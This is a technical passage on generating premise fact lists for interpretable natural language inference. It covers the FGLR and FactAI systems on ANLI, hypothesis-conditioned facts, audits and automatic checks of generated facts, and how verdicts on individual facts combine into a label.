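This approach suits NLI because a false alarm does little harm. If a program wrongly marks "Melbourne Symphony Orchestra" as uncovered, the generator still has those words to work from and will probably write a true but redundant fact. A false alarm in the extension prompt gives the generator no such words. The *AbsenceBench* results also support marking the gap, since scores rose by 35.7% on average when Fu and colleagues put a placeholder in place of each missing line.

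### When to choose a second list

A second list is the better choice for short premises like ANLI's, where the first list may already be nearly complete and nobody has found a gap in it. It needs no new kind of prompt, and the generator can produce it at the same time as the first. It also gives the classifier the same kind of facts it was trained on.

Independent samples of the same text can differ a great deal. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that looks for false statements in medical answers. A single run found 36 to 41% of them, and three runs together found 71 to 80%. More than half of the statements it found appeared in only one run. A second fact list may add much less, because listing facts is a different task from detecting errors.

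The lists should simply be joined. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted items from the same text five times. Keeping every item from all five samples recovered more of the target items than having the model merge the samples, because merging sometimes dropped a correct item that appeared in only one sample. Tuning the merge to keep more items did no better than plain joining. In NLI, a program can safely delete exact duplicates, since the classifier would give them the same verdict.

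More samples also bring more errors. When Chen and colleagues joined ten word lists from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the share of correct words found rose from 40% to 52%, but the share of listed words that were correct fell from 14% to 6%. Fact lists are far more accurate to begin with, but with 3% of facts unsupported, joining two lists with no overlap would raise the share of premises with at least one unsupported fact from one in eight to about one in four. One such fact can decide the label, so two lists seem a sensible limit unless the facts are checked afterwards.

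Extending the first list makes more sense for long, dense documents, where a first pass almost certainly misses something and a program can mark the uncovered text and check the additions. It may also catch facts that repeated sampling misses. Both Javier Torres lists came from the same model and left out the same birthplace, and a third list from that model might well have left it out too.

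## Generating a fact with the hypothesis in view

The third prompt gives the generator the hypothesis as well as the premise. The output is a hypothesis-conditioned fact, a single statement meant to help check that hypothesis. It is added to the plain list, and the classifier processes it like any other fact.

The prompt contains four worked examples, the new premise and hypothesis, and a request for one fact. The fact must be explicitly known from the premise and must be one that "can be used to verify if the hypothesis is true" (Stacey et al., 2024). Stacey and colleagues gave this harder task to the stronger text-davinci-003, which has to identify the parts of the premise that matter to the hypothesis before writing the fact.

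### Why the prompt requests only one fact

Generating a single fact conditioned on the hypothesis helps when the hypothesis combines details that are in separate facts on the list. The 2023 version gives the example of Sakis Rouvas, a Greek singer who has voiced both a hunchback and a car. If the list puts the two roles in separate facts, neither fact entails a hypothesis about both, so the label is neutral even though the classifier has made no mistake. A conditioned fact that names both roles solves this. Requesting several facts might not, since the generator could split the roles again.

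For the 2024 version, Stacey and colleagues read the facts for 100 validation pairs. With the plain lists, 46% of cases had no single fact that implied the whole hypothesis. Adding the conditioned facts reduced this to 21%. The percentages presumably refer to entailment pairs, because no fact should entail a neutral or contradicted hypothesis. The drop is the most direct evidence that the prompt works as intended, although some cases remained unsolved, including the one about Shostakovich's book.

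Another way to handle the Rouvas example would be to split the hypothesis, check the hunchback and the car separately, and label the pair as entailment if both parts follow from the premise. *Atomic-SNLI* reports that this rule fails in practice because existing models judge single facts much less accurately than whole sentences. If a model wrongly rejects any part, the pair loses its entailment label. A conditioned fact avoids this problem by leaving the hypothesis whole.

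### What the conditioned fact adds for the album

For the hypothesis that Marina Prior's album hit number 23 in 1992, the conditioned fact is that the album came out in November 1992 and peaked at number 23 on the ARIA Albums Chart. The plain lists give these two details separately.

This still doesn't establish when the album peaked. An album released in November 1992 could have kept climbing until January 1993. Stacey and colleagues don't print the official label for this pair. Most people would probably assume that an album peaks soon after its release and choose entailment, but a stricter reader would choose neutral. No fact taken from the premise could determine which label is right, because the premise doesn't date the peak either.

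The conditioned fact is also a word-for-word copy of the premise's second sentence, which the first prompt had split in two. Dividing the premise into sentences would have produced the same text without a language model.

The 2024 version includes two more conditioned facts, which add even less. One hypothesis is that Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the newspaper *Ottawa Sun* in the late nineties, and the conditioned fact repeats the 1988 purchase date already in the plain list. The other hypothesis is that a Scottish army unit served in air defence in the First World War, and the conditioned fact is that the unit served on the Western Front in that war. FGLR classified this fact as neutral and based its contradiction label on a different one, that the unit became an air defence unit and served as one in the Second World War.

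None of these three facts joins information from different sentences. They are only examples, and the fall from 46% to 21% suggests that conditioned facts often supply something the list lacks. But part of the benefit may come from rejoining information that the generator had split up.

### Why the training data has no conditioned facts

Stacey and colleagues generated conditioned facts only for the validation and test data, partly because of the cost. Unlike a plain list, a conditioned fact can be used for only one pair. According to its Hugging Face page, ANLI has 162,865 training pairs and 6,400 validation and test pairs, so covering the training data would have taken about 25 times as many requests to the stronger model.

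The other reason is that the wording of a conditioned fact can reveal the label. A generator given both texts might use "only" or "never" when the hypothesis is false, or write that the premise doesn't mention something when the pair is neutral. A classifier trained on thousands of such facts could learn to predict the label from this phrasing, without comparing the fact with the hypothesis. The human explanations in *e-SNLI* revealed their labels in much the same way.

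A classifier trained without conditioned facts can't learn cues specific to them. It may still have learned more general cues from the plain facts, such as using word overlap between a fact and the hypothesis as a sign of entailment. Only conditioned facts can copy wording from the hypothesis, because plain facts are generated without access to the hypothesis.

Leaving these facts out of training also creates a problem, because FGLR's training treats every entailment pair as having at least one fact that implies the hypothesis. If the training lists resemble the validation lists, nearly half of those pairs have no such fact, and the classifier has to learn to accept weaker support. Stacey and colleagues did find that FGLR often predicts entailment when a fact makes the hypothesis likely but doesn't fully imply it. FactAI, whose classifier learned from whole premises, was much less prone to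 this.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The conditioned fact improved accuracy more than a second list or an extended one did. On the validation data, FGLR scored 60.4% with the conditioned fact, 1.8 points more than with the combined list. The table uses results from the 2024 version to show the conditioned fact's effect on the three ANLI test sets combined. Each figure is an average of ten training runs.

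| System | Plain list only | With the conditioned fact | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactAI | 54.9% | 57.4% | 2.5 points |
| FGLR | 58.4% | 60.7% | 2.3 points |

FGLR leads FactAI by 5.8 points. Training the classifier on facts accounts for somewhat more than half of that, and the conditioned fact accounts for the rest. The two improvements seem nearly independent, because the conditioned fact helps both classifiers by about the same amount.

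DeBERTa-base, the model on which both systems are built, scored about 58.5% as an ordinary classifier that read the whole premise and gave no explanation. FGLR with a plain list only equals that, which is still a good result for a system whose decisions a reader can inspect. It leads by about two points, or roughly 70 more correct answers on 3,200 test pairs, only when a much larger model that has read both texts adds a sentence.

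The lead also depends on how good the ordinary classifier is. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the test with BERT-base, a weaker model, FGLR was 2.0 points ahead of it. With DeBERTa-large, a stronger one, FGLR was 0.4 points behind, even with the conditioned facts. One would expect this if the larger model that generates the facts were compensating for weaknesses in the classifier.

The other remedies for missing facts no longer help once the conditioned fact is included. With that fact added, FGLR scored 60.7% using the plain list, 60.3% using a combined list and 60.6% using an extended list. These differences are within the variation between training runs. The plain list may still omit many facts, but most of them don't matter to the hypothesis, and the conditioned fact can supply the one that does.

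### Two controls

Stacey and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on whether the comparison with the ordinary classifier is fair. In the first, they appended the generated facts to the input of the ordinary DeBERTa-base to see whether the facts added information the model lacked. Training failed, and accuracy was 33.4%, about the same as guessing. They took this as a sign that their original comparison was probably fair.

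That conclusion doesn't follow, because a classifier that has learned nothing would get the same score whether the facts contained a great deal of extra information or none. DeBERTa-base also failed to learn when trained on ConTRoL, another NLI dataset, without any facts, so such failures can have causes unrelated to the facts.

A simpler test would avoid the problem. The ordinary classifier already handles premises of several sentences, so an experimenter could train it as usual and add the conditioned fact to the end of each test premise. If accuracy rose to about 61%, the lead would be due to the larger model. If it stayed near 58.5%, the fact would help only because FGLR evaluates it separately.

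In the second, more informative control, the researchers trained a system with FGLR's design but gave it the full premise as a single piece, with no facts. It scored 59.3%, about a point above the ordinary classifier, so the design itself brings a small benefit.

Splitting the premise into a plain list of facts lowered the score by about a point, to 58.4%, compared with the system that read whole premises. Adding the conditioned fact raised FGLR's score to 60.7%, above that system's. On R1, however, the complete FGLR scored 71.8%, slightly below the 72.5% of the system that read whole premises.

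The system that read whole premises never received a fact conditioned on the hypothesis. Giving it one would allow the most direct comparison with FGLR, because both systems would then have the same design and the same help from the larger model. The sentence-based system that Stacey and colleagues trained in a similar way didn't receive one either. It scored 59.1% without any facts from a language model, which is already higher than FGLR's score with a plain list of facts.

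### Whether the generator partly decides the label

These results raise an objection to giving the generator the hypothesis. FGLR is supposed to divide the work between a generator that produces facts from the premise and a classifier that evaluates them. But a generator that also receives the hypothesis can predict the label and write a fact that leads the classifier to it. The label would still follow from the classifier's outputs, as the rules require, but a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect would have made part of the decision.

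Like any added fact, a conditioned fact can't push a pair towards neutral under the rules. It can change the label only if it provides something the list lacks, and it has no effect if it is irrelevant and the classifier judges it correctly.

The generator can do this legitimately, by joining two details or restoring an omitted one, or it can draw the inference itself. In the Ernest Jones example, the classifier needs the information that Oxford Street is in Europe. A generator given the hypothesis might state that the first store was in London, a European city, which would leave the classifier almost nothing to do except match words.

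Requiring a fact for every pair may encourage the model to slant its facts toward an answer, since in neutral pairs the premise contains nothing that would verify the hypothesis. Ideally, the model would return the nearest relevant detail, but it might overstate that detail so that it seems to settle whether the hypothesis is true.

In the 2024 version, Stacey and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5-turbo, given a few examples with written reasoning, labelled whole ANLI pairs with 59.4% accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo is a different model from the generator, text-davinci-003, but the result suggests that a language model of that period could label the pairs about as well as DeBERTa-base did. If the generator and DeBERTa-base made different mistakes, combining them would help even if the facts had no special value.

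However, accuracy fell to 42.8% when Stacey and colleagues replaced FGLR's classifier with GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged the facts with two examples as a guide. So FGLR's accuracy clearly depends heavily on its trained classifier.

FGLR's lead over DeBERTa-base also grew between R1 and R3, from 0.6 points to 3.6, as GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at labelling whole pairs went from 2.7 points below DeBERTa-base's to 4.2 points above it. This is at most a hint, because the gain in FGLR's score from the conditioned fact alone rose only from 2.2 points to 2.9.

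The best reply to the objection is that a reader can check whether the premise states the conditioned fact and then consider whether the fact supports the label. If the premise states the fact and the fact entails the hypothesis, the label is right, regardless of why the generator wrote the fact. This makes a conditioned fact much safer than a score or a label passed from one model to another.

The reply is weaker for facts that are true but incomplete. Suppose a premise states that a drug cured patients in one small trial and failed in a larger one. A fact that mentions only the small trial would pass a quick check, and a reader would have to read the rest of the premise to notice the omission. Checking the fact also doesn't show where the accuracy comes from. An experimenter who wants to know whether facts are a good basis for NLI still has to separate their contribution from that of the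 generator's own prediction about the hypothesis.

The conditioned facts came from a stronger model than the plain lists did, and that model had seen the hypothesis. An experiment could separate the possible causes of the gain by changing one thing at a time. If text-davinci-003, the stronger model, had also written the plain lists, the results would have shown how much of the gain came from using it. A current model could now write both. The next step would be to show the model the hypothesis but let it only copy text from the premise, so that it could still gather relevant details but couldn't adjust the wording or draw an inference.

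The experimenter would also need the generator's own label for each pair. The most useful pairs are those the generator gets wrong. If freely written facts led the classifier to the generator's wrong answer more often than copied text did, the generator would be passing on its label through the facts. If they didn't, the gain would more likely come from gathering information, as Stacey and colleagues intended.

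### Copying the evidence instead of writing it

In fact-checking, a model can select existing evidence with the claim in view instead of writing its own. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) describes a system called SIFT, which splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. For each part that applies, a language model copies a passage word for word from the evidence. It then checks the evidence against the full claim and changes its verdict if a passage supports or contradicts the claim as a whole.

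On FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, the language model Gemma2-9B was right 88.7% of the time when it gave a verdict in one step. Splitting the claim and judging the parts separately reduced this to 61.1%, and checking against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. Splitting lowered accuracy in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset tested, and in those ten the check recovered about 53% of the loss. Conditioning facts on the hypothesis follows a similar logic, because the plain list also loses connections that matter once the hypothesis is known.

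Dey and Collomosse also used a separate NLI model to measure how often the cited text entailed the claim. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct verdict 67.4% of the time in one step. But when it answered that the evidence supported the claim, the cited text entailed the claim in only 29.7% of cases, so a system can give the right answer and cite evidence that doesn't justify it. With SIFT, that share rose to 68.1%, while accuracy fell to 53.8%.

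FGLR is less exposed to this problem because it can output entailment only if its classifier judges that some fact entails the hypothesis. The remaining risks are a classifier error or a false fact. A developer can't detect classifier errors from FGLR's own verdicts, so a similar measurement would require a different NLI model, as Dey and Collomosse used when they repeated theirs with a second model.

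Copying rules out invented details, but the copied details may not belong together. Dey and Collomosse describe cases in which separate passages each support one part of a claim but don't describe a single event. The album fact has a milder version of this problem. Its year and chart position are both correct and relevant, but the year is the release year, and a quick reader may take the two details as proof of a claim that connects them.

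SIFT also can't use a later check to restore a passage that the model never copied out. FGLR largely avoids this limit because its classifier still has the plain list if the generator picks the wrong thing, as it did with the Scottish army unit.

Allowing only copied text would be a reasonable choice for NLI where errors have serious consequences. But it would bring back the pronouns and incomplete names that the fact lists were meant to remove, and if Sakis Rouvas's two roles were far apart in the text, it would rule out the kind of sentence that helped in his case. As a compromise, the generator could write the fact and quote the passages on which the fact is based, so that a reader could find them quickly.

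### Facts from outside the premise

Some premise-hypothesis pairs require knowledge that the premise doesn't contain. In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) give the example of a premise about a woman with "a very big grin" and the hypothesis that she has been shot. The pair is a contradiction only for a reader who knows that people who have been shot don't usually grin.

Two language models each wrote one piece of general knowledge for every pair after reading both the premise and the hypothesis. In a separate step, the same model chose the label with this statement added to its prompt. The comparison prompt had no added statement and asked for a short explanation instead. The table shows the accuracy on 2,000 ANLI pairs.

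| Correct label | Llama-3.1-70B, nothing added | Llama-3.1-70B, knowledge added | gpt-oss-120b, nothing added | gpt-oss-120b, knowledge added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 73.3% | 85.4% | 65.8% | 80.2% |
| Contradiction | 63.3% | 65.8% | 63.9% | 76.0% |
| Neutral | 51.4% | 36.9% | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| All pairs | 63.3% | 63.8% | 68.6% | 66.8% |

The added knowledge made both models better at recognising entailment and contradiction but much worse at recognising neutral pairs. Overall accuracy barely changed for Llama and fell for gpt-oss. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a woman helping a girl with an experiment, and the hypothesis is that a mother is helping her child. The generated statement was that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child. With this statement in its prompt, the model wrongly chose entailment.

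This is the kind of error one would expect from a generator with too much influence. A model that has seen the hypothesis writes something to connect it with the premise, whether or not a connection exists. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the added statement may not explain the whole change. Even so, anyone who uses conditioned facts should report accuracy for each label, because a stable overall score can hide a large drop on neutral pairs.

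Jayaweera and colleagues also tried using the added knowledge selectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how helpful each statement was, and the system used only the highly rated ones. Accuracy was then 3.9 to 8.5 points higher than with nothing added, across both models and both datasets. But the rating prompt included the correct label, so Claude could favour statements that led to the right answer. The researchers present this as an approximation of a perfect judge and acknowledge that such ratings are usually unavailable in practice, so the gains show the potential benefit of good selection rather than what a working system can achieve.

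General knowledge also fits poorly into a list of premise facts. "People who have been shot don't usually grin" neither entails nor contradicts anything about this woman, so a classifier that reads it alone should judge it neutral. The generator could combine it with the premise in one sentence, but a reader checking that sentence against the premise would find only part of it there.

It would be better to keep premise facts separate from general knowledge. The classifier could read each premise fact together with a clearly marked statement of general knowledge. The reader would then check the passage for the woman's grin and judge from experience whether people who have been shot tend to grin.

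## Checking generated facts for errors and omissions

The classifier treats every fact it receives as faithful to the premise, so an error in the list can affect both the label and the explanation. Stacey and colleagues manually checked a sample of the generated facts for both versions of their work. Later researchers have built automatic checks.

### Four kinds of fault

A generator sometimes adds a detail that the premise doesn't contain, such as *The Magic Roundabout* having 192 episodes. The number may well be right, since a language model can learn such facts in training. But with that fact in the list, the hypothesis that the programme had more than 150 episodes would be labelled entailment when it should be neutral.

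Some invented details are easy to overlook. In the 2024 version, the list of facts for the *Ottawa Sun* gives the newspaper's publisher as "Sun Media Toronto". The publisher is Sun Media in the premise, and "Toronto" probably came from Toronto Sun Publishing, a company in the next sentence.

A fact can also omit a connection, as when the one about *Testimony* leaves out that the book is Shostakovich's. A list can omit an entire fact, such as the boxer Javier Torres's birthplace, which was missing from both of his lists. Sometimes all the information needed for the hypothesis is in the list but spread across separate facts, as with the release date and chart position of Marina Prior's album.

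### The 2023 audit

For the 2023 version, Stacey and colleagues checked the combined lists for 119 pairs from the R1 test set. The lists held 1,008 facts, or about 8.5 per pair. The table shows how many pairs had each problem, before and after adding the conditioned fact.

| Problem | Combined list | Conditioned fact added |
|---|---|---|
| The label depends on several facts at once | 12 (10.1%) | 4 (3.4%) |
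| An essential fact is missing | 5 (4.2%) | 0 (0%) |
| A wrong fact would change the label | 3 (2.5%) | 4 (3.4%) |
| The model is right because of an invented fact | 1 (0.8%) | 2 (1.7%) |

The conditioned fact filled every gap and joined most of the separated details, as intended. It may also have introduced a few errors, but one extra pair in each of the last two rows is too small a difference to tell. With a sample this small, even a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

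The last row is small but important, because its pairs count as correct in any accuracy figure even though the explanation is false. Only someone who reads the facts would notice the error.

The audit counted a wrong fact only if it would change the label of the pair being checked, so these numbers don't give the share of the 1,008 facts that were false. ANLI has several hypotheses for the same premise, and a false fact that is harmless for one hypothesis can change the label for another. The figure of 192 episodes, for example, matters only when a hypothesis concerns the length of the series.

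With the conditioned fact included, at most eight of the 119 pairs (7%) had a fault that could lead to a wrong label. In the 2024 version, FGLR mislabelled 28% of the R1 test pairs. The two versions have different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the classifier caused most of the errors on R1.

### Why the 2024 audit looks worse

In the 2024 audit of 100 validation pairs, 46% had no single fact that implied the whole hypothesis with the plain lists, compared with 21% with the conditioned facts. The closest measure in the 2023 audit is the number of pairs that either needed several facts or lacked an essential one, which was at most 17 (14%) without the conditioned fact and four (3%) with it.

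This doesn't mean the facts had become worse. The 2023 sample came entirely from R1, the easiest round, while the validation data also includes harder rounds. The 2023 audit also covered two lists per premise, whereas FGLR in the 2024 version normally uses one.

The standards also differ. In 2024, Stacey and colleagues looked for a fact that "truly implies the entire hypothesis", which the one about *Testimony* does not. The 2023 categories concern whether the facts are enough to reach the right label. A fact that makes a hypothesis very likely might be enough, because NLI labels are based on ordinary reading.

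The percentages probably also have different denominators. The 2023 figures are shares of all 119 pairs, but the 2024 figures presumably apply only to entailment pairs. About a third of the R1 test set is entailment, so the 2023 sample should contain around 40 such pairs. If all 17 pairs with gaps were entailments, they would make up about 43% of those 40, close to the 46% found in 2024. Some of the 17 were probably contradictions, so the real share would be lower, but the denominator alone could explain much of the difference.

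In both audits, conditioned facts reduced the number of pairs with gaps, by about three quarters in 2023 and by just over half in 2024. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for ANLI as a whole.

### Auditing the facts without a hypothesis

An audit can also check the facts against their source alone, which is more useful when one list is used for many hypotheses. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) did this with facts drawn from medical conclusions. GPT-5.1 split each sentence into facts and replaced unclear references. A smaller model then filled in missing comparisons and conditions and removed irrelevant or repeated facts.

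Two doctors examined 469 facts from 200 sentences. They judged 96.4% of the facts faithful to the source and 96.0% complete, meaning they made sense on their own. For 98.0% of the sentences, the facts covered all the information, and for 90.5%, none of the facts was redundant.

Those questions check for invented details, lost links and missing facts. They can't reveal when information needed together is split across separate facts, because how much one fact needs to contain depends on the hypothesis. A thorough audit for NLI would therefore check the facts against the premise, then check them again with a sample of hypotheses.

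These results are encouraging for current generators, but the error rate depends on the text. In *ReqGenX*, unsupported facts usually made up less than 3% of the total, but they reached 9.2% for one collection of software requirements. A developer should therefore audit facts generated from the documents the system will handle.

### Testing whether the premise entails each fact

The most direct automatic check is to have a model make another NLI decision, with the original premise and the generated fact as the hypothesis. If the premise doesn't entail the fact, the generator has probably added or changed something. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls the property being tested grounded factuality, which means that the given text logically supports a statement, whether or not the statement is true.

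LLM-AggreFact is also the standard benchmark for such checkers. It combines 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. The score is balanced accuracy, for which *HalluGuard* (2025) gives this formula:

BAcc = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%, however few of the claims were unsupported.

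*HalluGuard* reports that MiniCheck-7B, a specialised model, scores 77.4%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best systems had reached about 79.5% by November 2026. One of those systems is their own commercial tool, which combines the answers of three models.

Hobbs and Hinson measured two commercial models separately, with one question per claim. Each accepted about 89% of the supported claims and rejected about 66% of the unsupported ones, a difference not visible in the average. The combined tool was stricter, accepting 82% and rejecting 77%.

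At those rates, automatically deleting rejected facts would be a poor way to clean a list that is already mostly correct. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 facts and 30 of them are false. A checker that accepts 89% of supported facts and rejects two thirds of unsupported ones would remove 20 false facts and about 107 correct ones. The share of false facts would fall from 3% to about 1%, but losing a correct fact could change a decision from entailment or contradiction to neutral.

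Generated facts may be easier to check than the claims in the benchmark, because they are short and usually stay close to the wording of the premise. The two single models did somewhat better on shorter documents, scoring about 80% on those under 200 words and about 74.5% on those of 800 words or more. Most ANLI premises would fall into the shorter group.

The size of a fact also affects how easily a checker can catch an error in it. One part of the benchmark consists of multi-sentence news summaries, which are often correct except for one detail. One of the single models caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. The combined tool caught 33, partly because it read the summaries one sentence at a time. A checker is therefore most likely to miss an invented detail in an oversized fact, like the one that repeats nearly a whole sentence about Sakis Rouvas.

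The check makes more sense as a warning. A program could have the generator rewrite a rejected fact, or pass the fact to a stronger model or a person. When both single models were confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, while 78% of all claims were supported. But this confident agreement covered only a fifth of the claims, so a system that relied on it would still have many facts to examine.

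Another easy check is to compare the numbers in a fact with those in the premise. This would flag the 192 episodes. Hobbs and Hinson included a rule of this kind, and it rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. Mismatches are therefore, again, better used to choose facts for review than to delete them.

### Separating false facts from unsupported ones

Some checkers distinguish a fact that contradicts the premise from one that merely goes beyond it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) splits a generated text into claims and uses a DeBERTa model trained for NLI to compare each claim with the whole source and with smaller pieces of it. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability from any piece minus its highest contradiction probability from any piece.

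A score near one means strong support, a score near minus one means contradiction, and a score near zero usually means that the source doesn't settle the claim. The fact about the 192 episodes should score near zero, and a fact giving the wrong purchase date for the *Ottawa Sun* should score well below zero. Neither belongs on the list, but a developer can use the difference to tell whether the generator is adding outside knowledge or misreading the text.

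On a set of news summaries, this method found 96 to 100% of the summaries with errors, depending on which language model had split them. Only 58 to 64% of the summaries it flagged had errors. When the same DeBERTa model checked each summary as a whole, 83% of the summaries it flagged had errors, but it found only 52% of the summaries with errors.

These rates are for whole summaries. A summary is flagged if any one of its claims is rejected, so false alarms accumulate across claims, and the rate for a single fact should be lower. Oukelmoun and colleagues trace some false contradictions to pronouns separated from the names they referred to. This should be less of a problem when the facts use full names and the premises are short enough to check whole.

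An entailment check can't detect a missing fact, a lost link or information spread across separate facts. The fact about *Testimony* passes because the premise entails it, even though it doesn't help judge the hypothesis.

Reversing the check could help detect omissions. A program would join all the facts into one text and test whether it entails each sentence of the premise. The sentence about the Melbourne Symphony Orchestra should fail if the facts never mention the orchestra, and so should a sentence that states a link missing from every fact. Jung and colleagues use a similar test to measure how much of an expert's conclusion an AI system has covered. The check may still miss omissions, since the pipeline that Fox and colleagues built on this principle for medical notes missed about three quarters of them.

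### Tying each fact to words in the premise

Another way to check a fact is to look for the words in the premise that it came from. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) did this for the ANLI facts that Stacey and colleagues had generated. They needed to know which part of the premise each fact covered to train a model to select text instead of writing it.

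Popovič and Färber first gave a language model ANLI pairs with the correct labels and had it highlight the words in the premise that determined each label. Its highlights overlapped well with ones made by hand. Words highlighted in both sets made up 69% of the words highlighted in either. They then trained a DeBERTa model on the language model's highlights, so that it could mark the decisive words without seeing the label.

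To locate a generated fact in the premise, the researchers gave the DeBERTa model the premise with the fact in place of the hypothesis, then converted the words it marked into a span. For the fact "The Ottawa Sun is published by Sun Media", the span is "It is published by Sun Media". If the model found no span, they discarded the fact as a possible hallucination.

The span is useful even when the fact is correct, because a reader can compare the fact with a few words instead of a whole passage. Spans can also reveal omissions, since any part of the premise that no span covers may contain a missing fact. A program can send that part back to the generator. *VeriFact* similarly looks for gaps by matching words.

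However, finding a span is weaker evidence than entailment. The fact about "Sun Media Toronto" would probably lead to the same span as the correct version, because most of it comes from that span. Finding a span also doesn't show that the generator replaced "it" with the right name.

The model that finds the spans has a more general weakness. It was only 33% accurate on HANS, a two-label dataset designed to expose models that rely on shared words and sentence patterns. HANS tests labels rather than spans, but the result suggests that the model could accept a false fact made of the right words. For example, in the *Ottawa Sun* premise, Postmedia acquired Sun Media's papers, and a fact that reversed the buyer and the seller would use almost the same words.

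The check can also remove a correct fact if the model fails to recognise a correct paraphrase. Popovič and Färber were preparing training data, so losing some correct facts was acceptable. Someone labelling new pairs would do better to keep a fact without a span and mark it for review.

### Removing repetitions and overlong output

Simple rules can detect some generator failures. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) used a model trained to split text into short statements. On long ANLI premises, the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself, which affected 7% of ANLI sentences.

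Their cleaning program removes duplicates, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. It also deletes any statement longer than 1.6 times the length of the source sentence plus 20 characters. For a 100-character sentence, the limit is 180 characters. The program keeps at most 16 statements per sentence, and if none remain, it uses the source sentence instead.

These rules take almost no compute and need no second model. They remove exact repetitions and statements that grow longer as a loop continues, but they don't remove false statements of normal length or statements with the wrong name. The splitting model also replaces pronouns, and Boufouss and colleagues warn that a wrong replacement passes unnoticed into the later stages.

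The filter can also lose correct facts, and Boufouss and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. A long statement may still be accurate. Near-duplicates that differ by a word or two pass the first rule and can fill the 16 places before the program reaches something new.

A loop may also mean that the model never reached the end of the premise. Deleting the repetitions would then leave a list that looks complete but omits part of the premise. Treating the loop as a failed attempt and generating the facts again would be safer. Boufouss and colleagues had their model choose the most likely next word every time, so a second attempt would need different settings or a different model to avoid the same loop.

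## Turning facts into a label

FGLR and FactAI both use the rules from the Ernest Jones example to turn the verdicts on individual facts into a label for the pair. The label is contradiction if any fact contradicts the hypothesis, otherwise entailment if any fact entails it, and otherwise neutral. One wrong verdict can therefore change the label, even if the classifier judges every other fact correctly.

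### Why one fact can decide the label

A single contradicting fact is enough to label a pair a contradiction, because a hypothesis is false if any part of it is false. One ANLI hypothesis is that *The Magic Roundabout* was a children's television show created and broadcast in 1964. The premise also describes a children's programme first broadcast in 1964, but it dates the programme's creation to 1963. A fact with that date makes the label contradiction, whatever the other facts contain. In the 2023 version, Stacey and colleagues report that only FGLR, of the models they compared, labelled this pair correctly.

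Entailment is more demanding, because every part of the hypothesis has to follow from the premise. The classifier compares each fact separately with the full hypothesis, so one fact has to entail all of it, even though different facts could support different parts.

This prevents the system from reasoning across facts, so it can miss an entailment, as in the Sakis Rouvas example, or a contradiction. Suppose the premise is that a shop opened in 1949 and its present owner was born in 1960, and the hypothesis is that the present owner opened the shop. Neither fact alone contradicts the hypothesis, so the system predicts neutral, even though the two facts together rule the hypothesis out.

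Stacey and colleagues found that FGLR could do well on ANLI without combining facts, but this restriction hurts its performance on some kinds of pair. In the 2023 version, they compared FGLR with an ordinary DeBERTa-large classifier, using categories that other researchers had assigned to the ANLI pairs. The ordinary classifier did 12.8% better on pairs about how likely an event is, where several weak clues may add up. FGLR did 7.8% better on pairs that require a logical conclusion or a link between cause and effect.

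The order of the rules matters only when a list contains both a contradicting fact and an entailing one. The label is then contradiction, even if the contradiction is false and the entailment is correct. A list can't contain both if every fact follows from the premise and every verdict is correct, unless the premise contradicts itself.

The 2022 system that split the hypothesis into spans used entailment as the default label, but with premise facts the default is neutral. This is safer because a hypothesis is no longer labeled as entailed just because the classifier found nothing decisive.

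### How errors add up

FactAI judges each fact with an ordinary NLI classifier, and a simple calculation suggests why this works badly. Suppose a pair is neutral and has m facts, all of them neutral towards the hypothesis. If the classifier wrongly calls each one a contradiction with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability that the label is wrong is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

The table gives the result for two values of p.

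| Number of pieces | Wrong labels at p = 5% | Wrong labels at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | 8% |

An ANLI premise has about three sentences, or five facts, and a combined list has eight or nine facts. A classifier that wrongly labels 5% of facts as contradictions would mislabel nearly a quarter of neutral pairs with a five-fact list. To keep the error rate for these pairs at 5%, it could mislabel only one fact in a hundred.

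These figures are illustrative rather than measured. Facts from one premise share names and dates, so errors on them probably occur together, which would make the true rate lower than the one in the table. But the calculation omits false entailments, which can also change a neutral label. Entailment pairs can be mislabeled too, because most of their facts are neutral and a false contradiction on any of them overrides the fact that entails the hypothesis.

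The ordinary classifier is also likely to make more errors on facts than on whole premises, because it never saw isolated facts in training. The 2024 version of Stacey and colleagues gives an example, the *Ottawa Sun* pair. FactAI correctly labeled the 1988 purchase as contradicting the claim of a purchase in the late nineties, but it wrongly gave the same label to the fact that Postmedia acquired Sun Media's papers in April 2015. The 2015 fact should have been neutral, because a newspaper can be sold more than once. The pair's overall label was correct only because the 1988 fact justified it.

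The other example is about the tennis player Judy Tegart Dalton, who was runner-up in ten tournaments. FactAI tended to treat this fact as contradicting the hypothesis that she won more than nine titles, although a player can do both. In both examples, the fact resembles the hypothesis but has a different number or date, and an ordinary classifier has probably learned that such mismatches often go with contradiction.

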